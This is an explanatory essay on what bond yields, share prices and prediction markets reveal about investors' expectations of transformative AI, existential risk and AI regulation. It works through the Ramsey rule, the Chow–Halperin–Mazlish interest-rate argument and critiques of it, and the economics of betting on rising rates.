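# What market prices reveal about expectations of AI regulation and risk

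## How a price can carry a forecast

People who buy bonds, shares or insurance are betting on the future, and they lose money when they bet badly. Economists have therefore long treated market prices as evidence of what investors expect, for example about inflation or an election. Since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, some have applied the same methods to artificial intelligence. They ask whether investors expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy as much as the industrial revolution did, and whether investors worry about existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses power over its own future. They also ask what investors expect governments to do, since a strict AI law could cost the owners of AI companies a lot of money, and owners have reason to consider that before the law passes.

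Several markets provide evidence about expectations of AI. Interest rates on government bonds should depend on how fast investors expect the economy to grow. Shares of chipmakers and software companies rise and fall with hopes for AI profits, and investors also trade shares of some private AI companies. Prediction markets sell contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens, such as a bill becoming law. Options and insurance pay out when something goes badly wrong. Unlike in a survey, a careless answer in these markets costs money. But apart from the prediction contracts, none of them exists to answer a question about AI. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, look for beliefs about AI in US government bonds, which have no direct connection to the technology, so inferring beliefs from their prices takes some theory.

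### One number, two unknowns

Take a company whose shares would be worth V if no strict AI law were ever going to pass. If the law does pass, the shares lose a fraction L of that value. Investors put the chance of the law at p. Ignore, for now, any extra reward they want for bearing risk. The share is then worth V(1 − L) with probability p and V with probability 1 − p, and the average works out as

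price = V(1 − pL).

With V at $100, p at 20% and L at 30%, the price is $94. If a committee vote raises p to 30%, the price drops to $91. In general, news that changes the probability by Δp changes the price by about Δp × L × V.

Anyone reading a price has to work backwards from it to the forecast. If a share falls by 3% on the day of the vote, that fits a 10-point rise in the chance of a law that would destroy 30% of the company's value. It fits equally well a 30-point rise in the chance of a much milder law that would destroy 10%. The fall doesn't show which forecast investors made, because it depends only on the probability multiplied by the loss. The level of the price is even less help than the change, since nobody observes what the company would be worth with no law in prospect. A share at $94 might be worth $100 without the threat of a law, or it might face no such threat.

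By the same arithmetic, the price falls by only (1 − p)L on the day a law passes, because investors had already marked it down by pL. If they thought the law 80% likely, a law that costs 30% of the company's value lowers the price by only 6 points that day. *What Were the Odds?* (Langer and Lemoine, 2020) therefore treats the price move around an event as a lower bound on its full effect, and one that can be arbitrarily loose. A small move can reflect either a small effect or a large one that investors expected. For example, oil prices barely reacted when OPEC failed to agree on production quotas in December 2015 and June 2016. After adjusting for how many traders had expected the failure, the paper finds that these were two of the more important meetings in its sample.

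A second price can help separate the change in an event's probability from the event's effect on share values. *How Prediction Markets Can Save Event Studies* (Snowberg, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2011) does this with prediction contracts on the 2004 US presidential election. On the afternoon of election day, leaked exit polls favoured John Kerry. The contract on George W. Bush's re-election fell by about 30 points, and futures on the S&P 500 share index fell by about 0.7%. Dividing the second change by the first implies that shares were worth 2.3% more under Bush. That night the polls turned out to be wrong, the contract rose 65 points and the futures rose 1.3%, which implies 2.0%. Comparing the two markets every half hour gave 2.1%. Without the contract, a researcher would have had to guess the odds beforehand and choose the period over which to measure the change in share prices. Snowberg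 and colleagues tried nine reasonable periods with three reasonable guesses, and the 27 estimates ranged from −7.5% to 12.8%, with one at 2.1%.

Option prices can also imply the probability of an event when no prediction contract exists. Suppose an option, the right to buy a share at a fixed price, has value only if a certain event happens. If it trades at 60 cents the day before the event and $5 the day after, and nothing else has changed, the implied probability beforehand was 60 cents divided by $5, or 12%. Langer and Lemoine also estimated 12% for the Republican sweep of the 2016 US elections, while polls, bookmakers and prediction markets had implied anything from 7% to 26%. The method needs options with extreme strike prices that people trade, so it suits large, dramatic events.

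### Why a feared outcome costs more than its odds

So far a dollar has counted as a dollar in every possible future. Investors do not see it that way. Money that arrives in a depression, when other income has dried up, is worth more to them than money that arrives in a boom, and they will pay extra for assets that deliver it. Economists put this into one equation:

price = E[M × payoff].

E is the probability-weighted average over possible futures. M is the stochastic discount factor, the weight that investors put today on one unit of consumption in a given future. Campbell (2014), in *Empirical Asset Pricing*, derives it from the choice between spending now and spending later. M is the satisfaction from a bit more consumption in that future, divided by the satisfaction from a bit more today, with a small discount for waiting. M is high in futures where people are poor and low in those where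 they are rich.

A made-up example with two possible futures shows how this affects a probability. Next year has a 90% chance of ordinary times and a 10% chance of a severe slump, and every investor believes these odds. M is 0.9 in ordinary times and 1.8 in the slump. A contract that pays $1 only in the slump costs 0.10 × 1.8, or 18 cents. A contract that pays $1 only in ordinary times costs 0.90 × 0.9, or 81 cents. Buying both guarantees $1 and costs 99 cents, so the riskless interest rate is about 1%. Dividing 18 cents by 99 cents gives 18.2%, the risk-neutral probability of the slump implied by the prices. Investors all believe the probability is 10%, and the rest of the 18.2% reflects their willingness to pay more for money when they will need it most. The slump has to be bad for the gap to be this wide. Under a common assumption about tastes (a relative risk aversion of two), M doubles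 when consumption is 29% lower.

A share in the AI company pays $100 in ordinary times and $70 in the slump. It pays $97 on average but costs only $93.60, because the loss comes at the worst moment. Its expected return is 3.6%, against 1% on the riskless contract, and the difference is the risk premium. The formula V(1 − pL), discounted at the riskless rate, still gives the price if p is the 18.2% probability implied by prices rather than the actual 10%.

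For AI, the error can go in either direction, depending on the outcome being priced. A law that hurt a few companies but left everyone else about as rich as before would barely change M, so the risk-neutral probability would be close to the one investors believe. If AI brought explosive growth, people would be richer and value an extra dollar less, so M would be low and the risk-neutral probability would understate the chance of that growth.

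Investors also disagree about how likely a slump is. Campbell shows that the price of a dollar in the slump equals each investor's own probability of the slump multiplied by the value that investor places on a dollar in it. Investors who think the slump likely buy protection against it, which leaves them better off if it comes, so they value an extra dollar there less. Trading stops when this product is the same for everyone, even though their probabilities still differ. The economist Paul Samuelson called the product a "util-prob". It does not contain a single market belief, though people, including economists, talk as if it did.

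In the extreme case of extinction, nobody is left to consume, so M is zero and a contract that pays only after extinction is worth nothing, however likely extinction is. Andrews and Farboodi point out that M could also fall to zero in a world so abundant that an extra dollar buys nothing anyone lacks. They conclude that a higher chance of either outcome lowers the price of every payment due on a given later date in the same proportion, so comparing two assets that pay on that date reveals nothing about that chance. It can show up only in the general price of future money, meaning interest rates.

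### Whether prices keep up with the news

All this assumes that investors' information gets into prices. The efficient market hypothesis says that it does, so nobody can reliably profit from information that is already available. Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama, Efficient Markets, and the Nobel Prize* explains that if traders see a sign of high future value that is not yet reflected in the price, they buy, which pushes the price up until they can no longer profit from the sign. In *Efficient Capital Markets*, Fama (1970) sorted tests of the hypothesis by the kind of information involved. In the weak form, prices reflect all past prices, so studying charts earns nothing extra. In the semi-strong form, they reflect all public information, which today would include the text of a draft AI bill and the published test scores of a new model. In the strong form, they also reflect private information,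 such as what a laboratory knows about a model it has not released. Fama thought in 1970 that the evidence favoured the weak and semi-strong forms, but he called the full hypothesis extreme and did not expect it to be literally true.

Even in an efficient market, where investors use all the available information about AI, their forecasts can be badly wrong if that information is poor.

Fama explained the difficulty of testing the efficient-market hypothesis to Walker in *Eugene Fama — For Whom is the Market Efficient?*: "You need a model that tells you how prices get formed." Suppose shares in AI companies beat the rest of the market for years. Investors may have been slow to grasp what AI would do, or they may have understood and demanded a high return for holding shares that would collapse in a slump. Deciding between these explanations takes a model of what the return ought to have been,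 so every test of efficiency is also a test of that model. This is the joint-hypothesis problem, and it applies equally to inferring investors' beliefs from prices. If bond prices look inconsistent with an expectation of transformative AI, investors may not hold that expectation, or the model that links it to bond prices may be wrong.

A price can stay wrong when the traders who would correct it run out of money first. Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Limits of Arbitrage*, start with a simple trade in two identical contracts on German government bonds, which sell for 240,000 marks in London and 245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader buys the cheap one, sells the expensive one, puts up a deposit of 6,500 marks and waits for the prices to meet. If the Frankfurt price first climbs to 250,000, the trader has to find another 5,000 marks at once, even though the potential profit has grown. Most such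 traders manage other people's money, and clients who see only a loss may pull out just when the price is furthest from where it should be. Economists call these costs and risks limits to arbitrage. If they matter for two identical contracts, they should matter more for a bet about AI that might take ten years to pay off.

### Dated news

Researchers deal with many of these problems by studying price changes over a few days instead of price levels. *Event Studies in Economics and Finance* (MacKinlay, 1997) describes this method, called an event study. The researcher takes a piece of news with a known date and picks a window around it, often the day itself and the day after. An earlier stretch of ordinary days, perhaps 120, is used to estimate how the share normally moves with the market. The abnormal return is the share's actual return in the window minus the return this relationship predicts,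 and it estimates the effect of the news. One event proves little because other things happen on the same day, so researchers average over many events to let the unrelated noise cancel out.

The economist Armen Alchian did something like this before the method had a name. At the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US military, he wanted to know which metal the designers of the hydrogen bomb were using. Nobody with clearance would tell him, so he followed the share prices of companies that produced the candidate metals through the second half of 1953. Lithium Corporation of America outperformed the others, and he correctly concluded that the metal was lithium. In January 1954 he circulated a memo called "The Stock Market Speaks". Two days later he was ordered to withdraw it, and Newhard (2014), in *The stock market speaks*, reports that it was confiscated and destroyed.

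In *Explosive returns*, Struby (2024) rebuilt the prices from old newspapers and ran the test properly. Alchian remembered the share rising from two or three dollars to about thirteen, but Struby describes a much smaller rise of more than 20%. The abnormal return is statistically significant at the usual 5% level by mid-November, but not if the baseline period of ordinary days ends in June instead of July. The story deserves its fame, but it is one correct guess supported by a fairly fragile statistic, and people don't retell the cases where somebody watched share prices and guessed wrong.

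Interpreting any price requires knowing who trades the asset, what it pays in the future that people hope for or fear, and what else moves its price. Alchian's lithium shares traded over the counter, away from the main exchange, and Struby suspects that thin trading delayed the news's effect on the price. The shares were a good instrument because a lithium producer plainly earns more if the bomb needs lithium. Many assets that people cite as evidence about AI catastrophe have no such clear link, and some would pay nothing that anyone could spend after a catastrophe. The lithium shares could also have risen for reasons unrelated to the bomb. On 30 November the company reported revenue per share eight times higher than a year before, and traders who had heard about the sales could have bought for that reason alone. Other news can also distort the reaction of a whole stock index to an election.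 When the Democrats took Congress in 2006, a window of a few hours would have suggested that their winning the House lowered the S&P 500 by more than 2%. Snowberg and colleagues calculate that a longer window would have shown a gain of more than 2%, because it included the resignation of the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld.

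## Real interest rates as a forecast of transformative AI

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in a January 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site where AI risk is often discussed, that real interest rates (rates after expected inflation) might serve as a forecast of transformative AI. Someone who expects to be very rich in ten years has little reason to save now, and someone who expects to be dead by then has none. So if many investors expected transformative AI soon, they would save less and borrow more, whether they were hopeful or frightened. With fewer people willing to lend, real interest rates would rise.

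Long-term real rates were low at the time. The US government sells TIPS, bonds whose payments rise with inflation, so their yield is a real interest rate. The 30-year yield averaged 0.7% in 2022 and ended the year at 1.6%. In autumn 2021 Britain had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4%, so a buyer who held it until 2071 would get back about 30% of the purchasing power they paid. Chow and colleagues saw two possible explanations. Investors may be right that transformative AI is decades away, in which case people who expect it soon should reconsider. Or investors may be badly wrong, in which case anyone who knows better can bet on rising rates, though they may never get to use the profits. Chow and colleagues took the efficient market hypothesis as a reasonable starting point, which favours the first explanation, but called their argument one model among several.

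Interest rates are an indirect measure of expectations about AI, and Halperin would have preferred a direct one. He told Benzell and Fradkin, in the *Basil Halperin* episode of their economics podcast, that he searches from time to time for a heavily traded, long-dated market on the arrival of advanced AI or on very fast economic growth, and finds none. Forecasters on the site Metaculus don't lose money when they are wrong. The best contract he knew of, on the prediction market Kalshi, was on whether an AI would, by 2030, pass a demanding version of the Turing test, which measures whether a machine can be mistaken for a human in conversation.

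### The Ramsey rule

The link between growth and interest rates follows from the pricing equation in the previous section. A safe bond that pays one unit of consumption next year costs E[M], the average value of the stochastic discount factor, and its price is also 1/(1 + r), where r is the real interest rate. Economists usually assume that the satisfaction from a bit more consumption, which M compares between next year and today, is proportional to C^(−1/σ), where C is consumption and σ is the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which measures how readily people shift consumption between now and later when the interest rate changes. If consumption grows at a known rate g, and people discount the future at a rate ρ, then

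M = (1 + g)^(−1/σ) / (1 + ρ).

Since 1 + r equals 1/M, taking logarithms gives, approximately,

r = ρ + g/σ.

This is the Ramsey rule. People who expect to be richer next year want to spend some of that wealth now, and r has to be high enough to stop them. The smaller σ is, the more they dislike uneven consumption and the higher r has to go. (The slump example in the previous section, with a relative risk aversion of two, corresponds to σ = 0.5.)

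Suppose there is a chance δ that nobody is alive next year. M is zero in that case, so the bond's price falls by the fraction δ and its yield rises by about δ. A 1% yearly risk of extinction therefore adds about one percentage point to the interest rate, just as a 1-point increase in impatience would, so extinction risk is usually included in ρ.

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), the fuller version of the argument, sets σ to 1 and ρ to 1%. Growth of 1% a year per person then gives a real rate of 2%, close to what rich countries were paying. Growth of 30%, the paper's threshold for transformative AI, gives 31%. Economists' estimates of σ mostly run from 0.2 to 2, and even a value of 2 gives 16% at that growth rate. Real rates in the paper's data have never gone above 5%. Explosive growth would raise long-term rates even if it were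 decades away. If everyone knew that it would begin in 25 years, a 30-year bond would yield about 6.8%, the average of 25 years at 2% and five at 31%.

### Growth and interest rates in the data

The economist Tyler Cowen's "Third Law" is that all propositions about real interest rates are wrong. Chow and colleagues blame bad measurement. Most bonds pay a fixed number of dollars, so a researcher has to estimate expected inflation, usually by extrapolating from past inflation, and subtract it. Inflation-linked bonds don't require this estimate, though their yields still include some compensation for risk and for being harder to sell.

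In the forum post they compared the yield on these bonds at the end of each year with economic growth over the next 10, 15 or 20 years. The British figures start in 1985, the Canadian in 1991, the Australian in 1995 and the American in 1999. Higher yields were followed by faster growth. Their line of best fit turned the US ten-year yield at the end of 2022, also 1.6%, into a forecast of 2.6% annual growth over the following decade, which is too low to include an AI-driven growth explosion. But they ran no statistical tests, and the graphs give less evidence than the number of dots suggests. Growth figures up to 2022 allow only 14 starting years for the US at the ten-year horizon, and at most two of those 14 decades do not overlap. The four economies also tend to speed up and slow down together. Populations aged and retirements grew longer over the same period, which affects interest rates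 too.

Chow and colleagues also ran a larger test, using ten-year forecasts of growth and inflation for 89 countries from Consensus Economics, which surveys professional forecasters. Subtracting forecast inflation from the yield on ordinary bonds gives a real rate even for countries that issue no inflation-linked ones. They also subtracted an allowance for the risk that the government defaults, based on the price of insurance against default. An extra percentage point of expected growth went with a real rate about 0.6 points higher when they used inflation-linked bonds and 0.2 points higher with ordinary ones. They trusted changes over time more than levels, because a constant error in measuring a country's rate cancels out. When forecasters raised their growth forecast by a point, the real rate rose by between 0.2 and 1 points, and by 0.53 on average. Changes in expected growth explained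 between 1% and 10% of the variation in rates.

Under the Ramsey rule this coefficient is 1/σ, so 0.53 implies a σ of nearly 2. Raising growth from 1% to 30% would then add about 15 points to the real rate instead of 29. That would still be an enormous increase, but it is a long extrapolation. The regressions on consecutive surveys exclude every revision of expected growth larger than half a point.

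They also wanted to show that higher growth expectations cause higher interest rates. A burst of valuable patents should raise expected growth for reasons unrelated to interest rates, so they planned to check whether rates rise afterwards. The 2023 version states that new patents raise both later growth and real interest rates, but its section on patents gives no estimates and ends with "In progress". According to Andrews and Farboodi, the June 2026 version shows a positive correlation across countries between medium-term real rates and both expected and realised growth. In 2026 remarks that Scott Sumner quotes in his newsletter, Halperin described the link as correlational and put the slope at around one.

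Earlier researchers had mostly found a weak or even negative relationship between real interest rates and growth. Many of them used short-term rates, and over a few years rates can affect growth, as when a central bank raises rates and the economy slows. Over ten years, prices and wages have time to adjust, so the effect of growth on rates is more likely to show.

Chow and colleagues found almost no evidence in the literature on how interest rates respond to extinction risk, so they rely on studies of individuals. When a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy in parts of Malawi, people there saved more and spent more on education. In another study, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies show that people invest less when they expect to die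 sooner, but nobody has shown that bond yields respond to a fear that everyone will die.

The prospect of a disaster that leaves survivors probably lowers real interest rates, unlike the prospect of extinction, because people save more to protect themselves. Existential risk from AI includes permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. Investors who expected to survive in poverty in a world controlled by AI systems would have a reason to save more, as long as they thought their bonds would still be honoured.

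### How small the signal is

A rate of 31% assumes that everyone is certain of explosive growth. With more ordinary beliefs the effect is much smaller. Take a bond that pays one unit of consumption in T years, and suppose investors think there is a probability p that transformative AI arrives before then. At worst the bond is worth nothing if AI does arrive, because everyone is dead or too rich to care. If its value in all the other futures stays the same, its price falls by at most the fraction p. The price equals e^(−yT), where y is the yield, so the yield rises by at most

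−ln(1 − p)/T.

The table gives this maximum rise in percentage points.

| Probability of transformative AI before the bond pays | 10-year bond | 20-year bond | 30-year bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| 20% | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 6.9 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| 80% | 16.1 | 8.0 | 5.4 |

If investors see a 10% chance of a 31% interest rate over the next 20 years and a 90% chance of a 2% rate, a 20-year bond yields about 2.5%, well below the 4.9% weighted average of the two rates. This is because investors average the bond's possible values, and the bond is worth almost nothing if the economy grows by 30% a year for 20 years. Its price therefore comes almost entirely from the 90% chance of a 2% rate.

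If explosive growth begins late, the effect is smaller still. If it covered only the last five years of a 20-year bond, consumption at the end would be about 3.5 times what it would otherwise have been, and with σ = 1 the bond would keep 28% of its value. A 10% chance of this would add a little under 0.4 points to the yield.

In the forum post, Chow and colleagues wrote that markets "are decisively rejecting" timelines of ten years or less. They are right that markets rejected confident forecasts of such timelines. If investors had thought transformative AI was 80% likely within ten years and had expected it to make bonds worthless, the ten-year yield would have been 16 percentage points higher, which would have been obvious. A 10% chance would have added about one point at most. That could easily have gone unnoticed, because the US ten-year real yield rose by more than two and a half points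 between March and December 2022, from below −1% to 1.6%, while the Federal Reserve was fighting inflation.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher whose estimates Chow and colleagues use as a benchmark, put the median date for transformative AI at 2040 in her 2022 update. A 50% chance within 18 years could raise the real yield on an 18-year bond by up to 3.9 percentage points. The 10-year and 30-year real yields were both 1.6% at the end of 2022. If investors had shared Cotra's forecast and expected transformative AI to make bonds worthless, the yield without AI would have been about −2.2%, at a time when the Federal Reserve was raising rates sharply. That is hard to believe, so low rates were fair evidence that investors as a whole expected something slower or less dramatic than she did.

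Real interest rates could not distinguish a slower AI transformation from a less dramatic one. The formula gives a maximum, and a low yield counts fully only against a forecast in which the bond loses nearly all its value. In a March 2026 interview, Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin called the exercise "a simple gut check" and said that growth of 5% a year, though astounding by American standards, would be hard to detect from interest rates.

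### Growth that would not raise rates

This argument assumes that growth makes an extra unit of consumption less valuable. The economist Philip Trammell has shown that this need not happen if growth also brings new things to buy. A landowner in 1800 who already had several houses would have gained little from another thousand pounds, but he would have paid a great deal for antibiotics if they had existed. If AI leads to treatments for ageing, people may still want more money in 2050, however rich they are by then, and will save for it now. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) also objects that economic growth "is not really one thing".

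How much this weakens the argument depends on how far new goods have kept extra money valuable so far. In the discussion of *agi cannot be predicted from real interest rates*, another post on the forum, one contributor judged that new goods have slowed the fall in the value of extra consumption without reversing it. On this view, most investors who expected AI to greatly increase their own consumption would still expect an extra dollar to matter less to them. The figures for 89 countries are consistent with this, since past growth also brought new goods and real rates still tended to rise with it. New goods are therefore a good reason to expect a smaller rise in rates, but a weak reason to expect no rise at all.

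People may also judge what they have by what their neighbours have. If they cared only about the gap, growth that made everyone richer by the same amount would give them no reason to save less, and interest rates would not change. Few economists think people are that competitive, and a higher expected risk of extinction would raise rates even if they were.

Uncertainty about growth is a more serious problem. If growth varies around its average g in the standard bell-shaped way (on a logarithmic scale) with variance Var, the Ramsey rule becomes

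r = ρ + g/σ − Var/(2σ²).

The last term in this formula reflects precautionary saving and is normally tiny. With σ = 1 and a standard deviation of growth of 2 percentage points, it lowers the rate by 0.02 points. The standard deviation would have to be about 24 points to cancel a 3-point rise in expected growth.

The formula treats good and bad surprises as equally likely, but bond buyers may have one particular bad surprise in mind. Suppose investors see a 10% chance that AI halves their consumption within 20 years, for example by making their work worthless. With a relative risk aversion of two, a unit of consumption is worth four times as much to them in that future. A safe bond then becomes 30% more valuable, because 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3, and the yield on a 20-year bond falls by 1.3 percentage points. This fall is more than twice as large as the rise that a 10% chance of extinction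 could cause. The effects differ in size because a payment can never be worth less than nothing to its recipient, but it can be worth many times more to someone who has become poor. Low rates are therefore compatible with considerable worry about AI, if people mainly worry about their own incomes.

### Who gains, and who sets the rate

In the forum post, Chow and colleagues considered the problem of unequal gains and thought it overrated. They argued that prices roughly reflect an average of investors weighted by wealth, so if a small elite became extremely rich, its wish to spend early would set the interest rate. They also doubted that an economy could grow by 30% a year without benefiting nearly everyone.

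Their later paper casts doubt on the first of these replies. It covers models in which people can neither insure against losing their income nor borrow freely, so the interest rate depends on the marginal saver, the person who most wants to save. In the simplest version, r = ρ + g/σ − γ, where γ reflects the risks this person faces. Growth still raises the rate, but from a lower starting point, and the relationship gets more complicated if people's personal risks change with the economy. For example, if the marginal saver is an accountant who expects AI to replace her, she wants more safe bonds as she sees more progress. The owners of AI companies might like to borrow against their future wealth to spend more now, which would push rates up, but they can only do so if somebody will lend to them.

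Unequal gains from AI could also raise interest rates. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which AI takes over work and the wages go to whoever controls the AI systems. Each household's share of those wages depends on its wealth when the technology arrives, so households cut their spending now to build up more wealth than others. Consumption is then low today compared with later, which implies a high interest rate under the Ramsey rule. If shares are proportional to wealth, one-year rates rise to between 10% and 16%, against about 3% without this competition. The return on ordinary capital meanwhile falls, because households accept a lower return in exchange for a bigger claim on the AI economy.

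These rates can exceed the maximum in the table, which assumed that the bond keeps its value in every future where AI fails to arrive in time. In Maresca's model, the race reduces spending today, so a payment next year is worth less by comparison whatever happens. If the model were right, ordinary short-term rates would be much stronger evidence against transformative AI than Chow and colleagues claimed, because even the one-year rate would reflect expectations of it. But the result depends heavily on how the gains are divided. A government that taxed AI profits and shared them would remove most of the reason to race. Maresca has since built another model, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), in which the safe rate falls to nearly zero while growth rises to 11%.

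### Rates since 2022

Real rates have risen since the forum post. On 31 March 2026 Halperin put the US 30-year real yield at 2.75%, the highest in 20 or 25 years, though still within the historical range. That is 1.15 percentage points higher than at the end of 2022. If AI caused the whole rise, the formula would imply that the probability investors give to no transformation before the bonds mature had fallen by at least 29% relative to its level at the end of 2022. Halperin thought monetary policy probably explained most of the rise, and that technology companies' borrowing to build data centres was probably adding to it. Meta alone had just issued a bond of about $27 billion. AI investment can therefore raise interest rates well before anyone expects AI to transform the economy.

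Economists who follow interest rates focus mostly on the neutral rate, or r*, the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) reports that the neutral rate implied by the Blue Chip survey of professional forecasters fell by just over two percentage points before the pandemic and rose by about one point between 2020 and 2025. Federal Reserve officials' forecasts show a similar fall and rise. These estimates are far below the rates that would accompany 30% growth, which economists do not forecast either. In a 2023 survey of European economists cited by Chow and colleagues, 64% thought AI would raise global growth to between 4% and 6% over the next decade, though many of them said they expected less. The rest expected no change.

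Officials disagree about whether AI will raise or lower the neutral rate. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, argued in February 2026 that companies will want more capital to make use of AI, while households that expect higher wages will save less. Both would push the rate up, and he said he had modestly raised his long-run estimate because of higher productivity. Kevin Warsh, who now chairs the Federal Reserve, and the former governor Stephen Miran think AI will make goods cheaper to produce and hold inflation down, so the central bank can keep real rates lower without overheating the economy. Warsh and Miran are mainly concerned with how low the central bank can keep rates over the next few years, and Chow and colleagues with how much people will want to save over decades, so both views could be right.

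To test whether news explains the rise, Christensen and Rudebusch added up the changes in four daily estimates of the neutral rate over the three days around each event. News about government deficits accounted for about a fifth of the increase. The estimates fell around Federal Reserve meetings and releases of new AI models. Three-day windows may miss some news that reached investors gradually, through rumours and company earnings calls. Other possible causes, such as Asian exporters and oil producers buying fewer Western bonds, are global and have no single date. Most of the rise of about one point remains unexplained. By comparison, a 20% chance of transformative AI within 20 years would add at most 1.1 points to a 20-year yield.

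## Whether anyone profits from correcting the price

Hopes and fears about AI affect bond yields only if the people who hold them buy or sell something, and most people trade because they expect to gain. Someone who expects extinction or explosive growth within ten years, when long-term yields are low, can borrow for a long time and spend the money, sell long-term bonds short, or buy shares in AI companies. If none of these is worthwhile for her, she will probably do nothing, and low yields are then poor evidence about what people like her believe.

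### Borrowing and spending

Someone who expects human extinction can benefit from borrowing immediately, even if nobody else ever comes to share her view. In their forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish imagine a person who sees a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct next year and can borrow at zero interest. If she borrows $10, she expects to repay $5, so borrowing looks attractive until the interest rate reaches 100%. If the world survives, she has to repay in full and live on less. Banks also limit how much she can borrow, since they lend against income or property.

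The gain is also smaller than it sounds. Suppose she has $3 million to spend over 30 years, earns no interest and values consumption as in the Ramsey rule with σ = 1. With no risk of extinction, she would spend $100,000 a year. If she sees a 50% chance that everyone dies at the end of year ten, her best plan is to spend $150,000 a year until then and $75,000 a year afterwards. Switching to that plan is worth as much to her as spending 6% more every year. If she puts the chance at 10%, her best plan is to spend about $107,000 a year and then $96,000, and switching is worth as much as spending about $126 more every year.

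At that price she has little reason to find out whether the chance is 1% or 10%. A commenter on *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines* by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made the same point about professionals, arguing that clients pay analysts to compare companies but no client pays one to estimate the chance that the world ends. Yet if all savers ignored a 10% chance of extinction, the yield on a 20-year bond could be half a percentage point too low, and the error could persist because it costs each saver almost nothing.

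### Selling bonds short

A short seller borrows a bond, sells it and later buys it back to return it, so she gains if yields rise and the price falls. The forum post recommended this trade to anyone who was sure that transformative AI was near. Its example was a fund of long-dated TIPS. Chow and colleagues expected the fund to lose 60% of its value if yields rose by three points, roughly the rise their model gives if investors adopted Cotra's forecast. They multiplied the rise by the fund's sensitivity to yields, which overstates the loss from a large rise. A bond with a single payment in 20 years would lose 45% if yields rose by three points.

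The trade has made money so far. The US government sold 30-year TIPS in August 2026 at a real yield of 2.973%, the highest for that maturity since October 2001 (Enna 2026, *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%*). Someone who shorted a single-payment 30-year TIPS at the end of 2022, at a real yield of 1.6%, would have gained about 26% after inflation, before fees. Morningstar (2026) attributes the whole rise in long-term yields to real rates, because the inflation rate implied by 30-year bonds has stayed near 2.3% for five years. Chow and colleagues had this kind of rise in mind, but Halperin himself credited monetary policy with most of it, so the short seller made money without the market adopting her view of AI.

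While she waits, she also owes the bond's lender the interest on it. DoubleLine's *The Parallel Rise in Real and Nominal Yields* (2026) reports that the yield on ordinary 30-year Treasury bonds peaked at 5.27% that summer, the highest since 2007. She earns a short-term rate on the cash from the sale, so her net cost is the gap between the two rates plus a borrowing fee.

Suppose this cost is 1% a year, and she keeps $100,000 of 20-year bonds short for ten years, replacing them as they age. Her total cost is $10,000. If yields rise by three points at the end, she makes $45,000 before that cost. If they never move, she loses the $10,000. She breaks even on average if the chance of the rise is 22%. If the chance is 50%, her expected profit is $12,500, a modest return of about 1.2% a year on the size of the position.

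She can raise the return by putting up a smaller deposit, but then she may not be able to hold the position for ten years. If she deposits $20,000, a fall in yields of 0.9 points would wipe it out, and her broker would demand more money or close the position well before that. The 30-year real yield fell by more than three points between October 2001 and the start of 2022, so a short seller betting on a rise could have been losing money for two decades. Governments can also move the price. The day before the August 2026 auction, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the government would double its purchases of its own long-term bonds, and 30-year yields briefly fell by about nine basis points. A fall of that size in the 20-year yield would cost her 9% of her deposit. The limits to arbitrage that Shleifer and Vishny described for two identical contracts are much tighter here, because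 nothing forces the price to correct by any date.

An investor who bets that AI will raise yields could be right about AI and still lose money. In an economic model described on Marginal Revolution, AI speeds up growth but slightly lowers yields at every maturity. Andrews and Farboodi also find that yields have tended to fall around releases of new AI models.

### Buying AI shares

Shares in AI companies can be profitable long before transformative AI arrives, because they rise when investors expect higher AI profits. The owner can then sell them and spend the money while it is still useful. A buyer who pays in full owes no interest and faces no margin calls, though she can lose a lot if investors become less enthusiastic. Chow and colleagues argue that share prices are a bad way to forecast transformative AI, partly because the companies that build it may not be listed or may not keep the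 profits. They still accept that shares could be a good way to make money from it.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written widely on AI forecasting, went further in a comment on a critique of the forum post. He wrote that many investors he knew expected transformative AI soon and bought AI shares because the returns were better than those from betting on interest rates. Some also liked cheap 30-year mortgages. He added that shares could rise even if AI would eventually kill or expropriate every investor, as long as enough investors thought ownership would continue to matter. If he is right, the people with the most relevant forecasts mostly trade shares rather than bonds, and bond yields reflect their views late or not at all.

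### Money that arrives too late

The critique that Shulman was answering, *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines* (Jakob, 2023), goes furthest in denying that anyone can profit from correcting bond yields. (EMH is the efficient market hypothesis, and AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do nearly any mental work people can do.) Jakob accepts Chow and colleagues' main premise that transformative AI means either extinction or explosive growth that most investors share, so a dollar afterwards is worth far less than a dollar today.

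Jakob then argues that interest rates can rise only if a great many people save less or a few well-informed investors bet heavily on higher rates. He accepts that lower saving would work but thinks it would take tens of millions of people. The world saves between a quarter and a third of its roughly $100 trillion annual output, so a billionaire who spent an extra billion dollars in a year would reduce world saving by at most 0.004%.

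Well-informed investors bet in order to have more money later. If transformative AI has arrived by then, they will be either dead or so rich that the extra money hardly matters to them. They can benefit only if rates rise before it arrives, and Jakob sees no reason to expect that unless ordinary savers change their habits. So an investor is betting that most consumers will see transformative AI coming early enough for her to enjoy the winnings, and that they will respond by saving less. They might instead save more, for fear of losing their jobs. Jakob concludes that interest rates reflect the expectations of upper-middle-class consumers in the US and Europe more than those of the best-informed investors.

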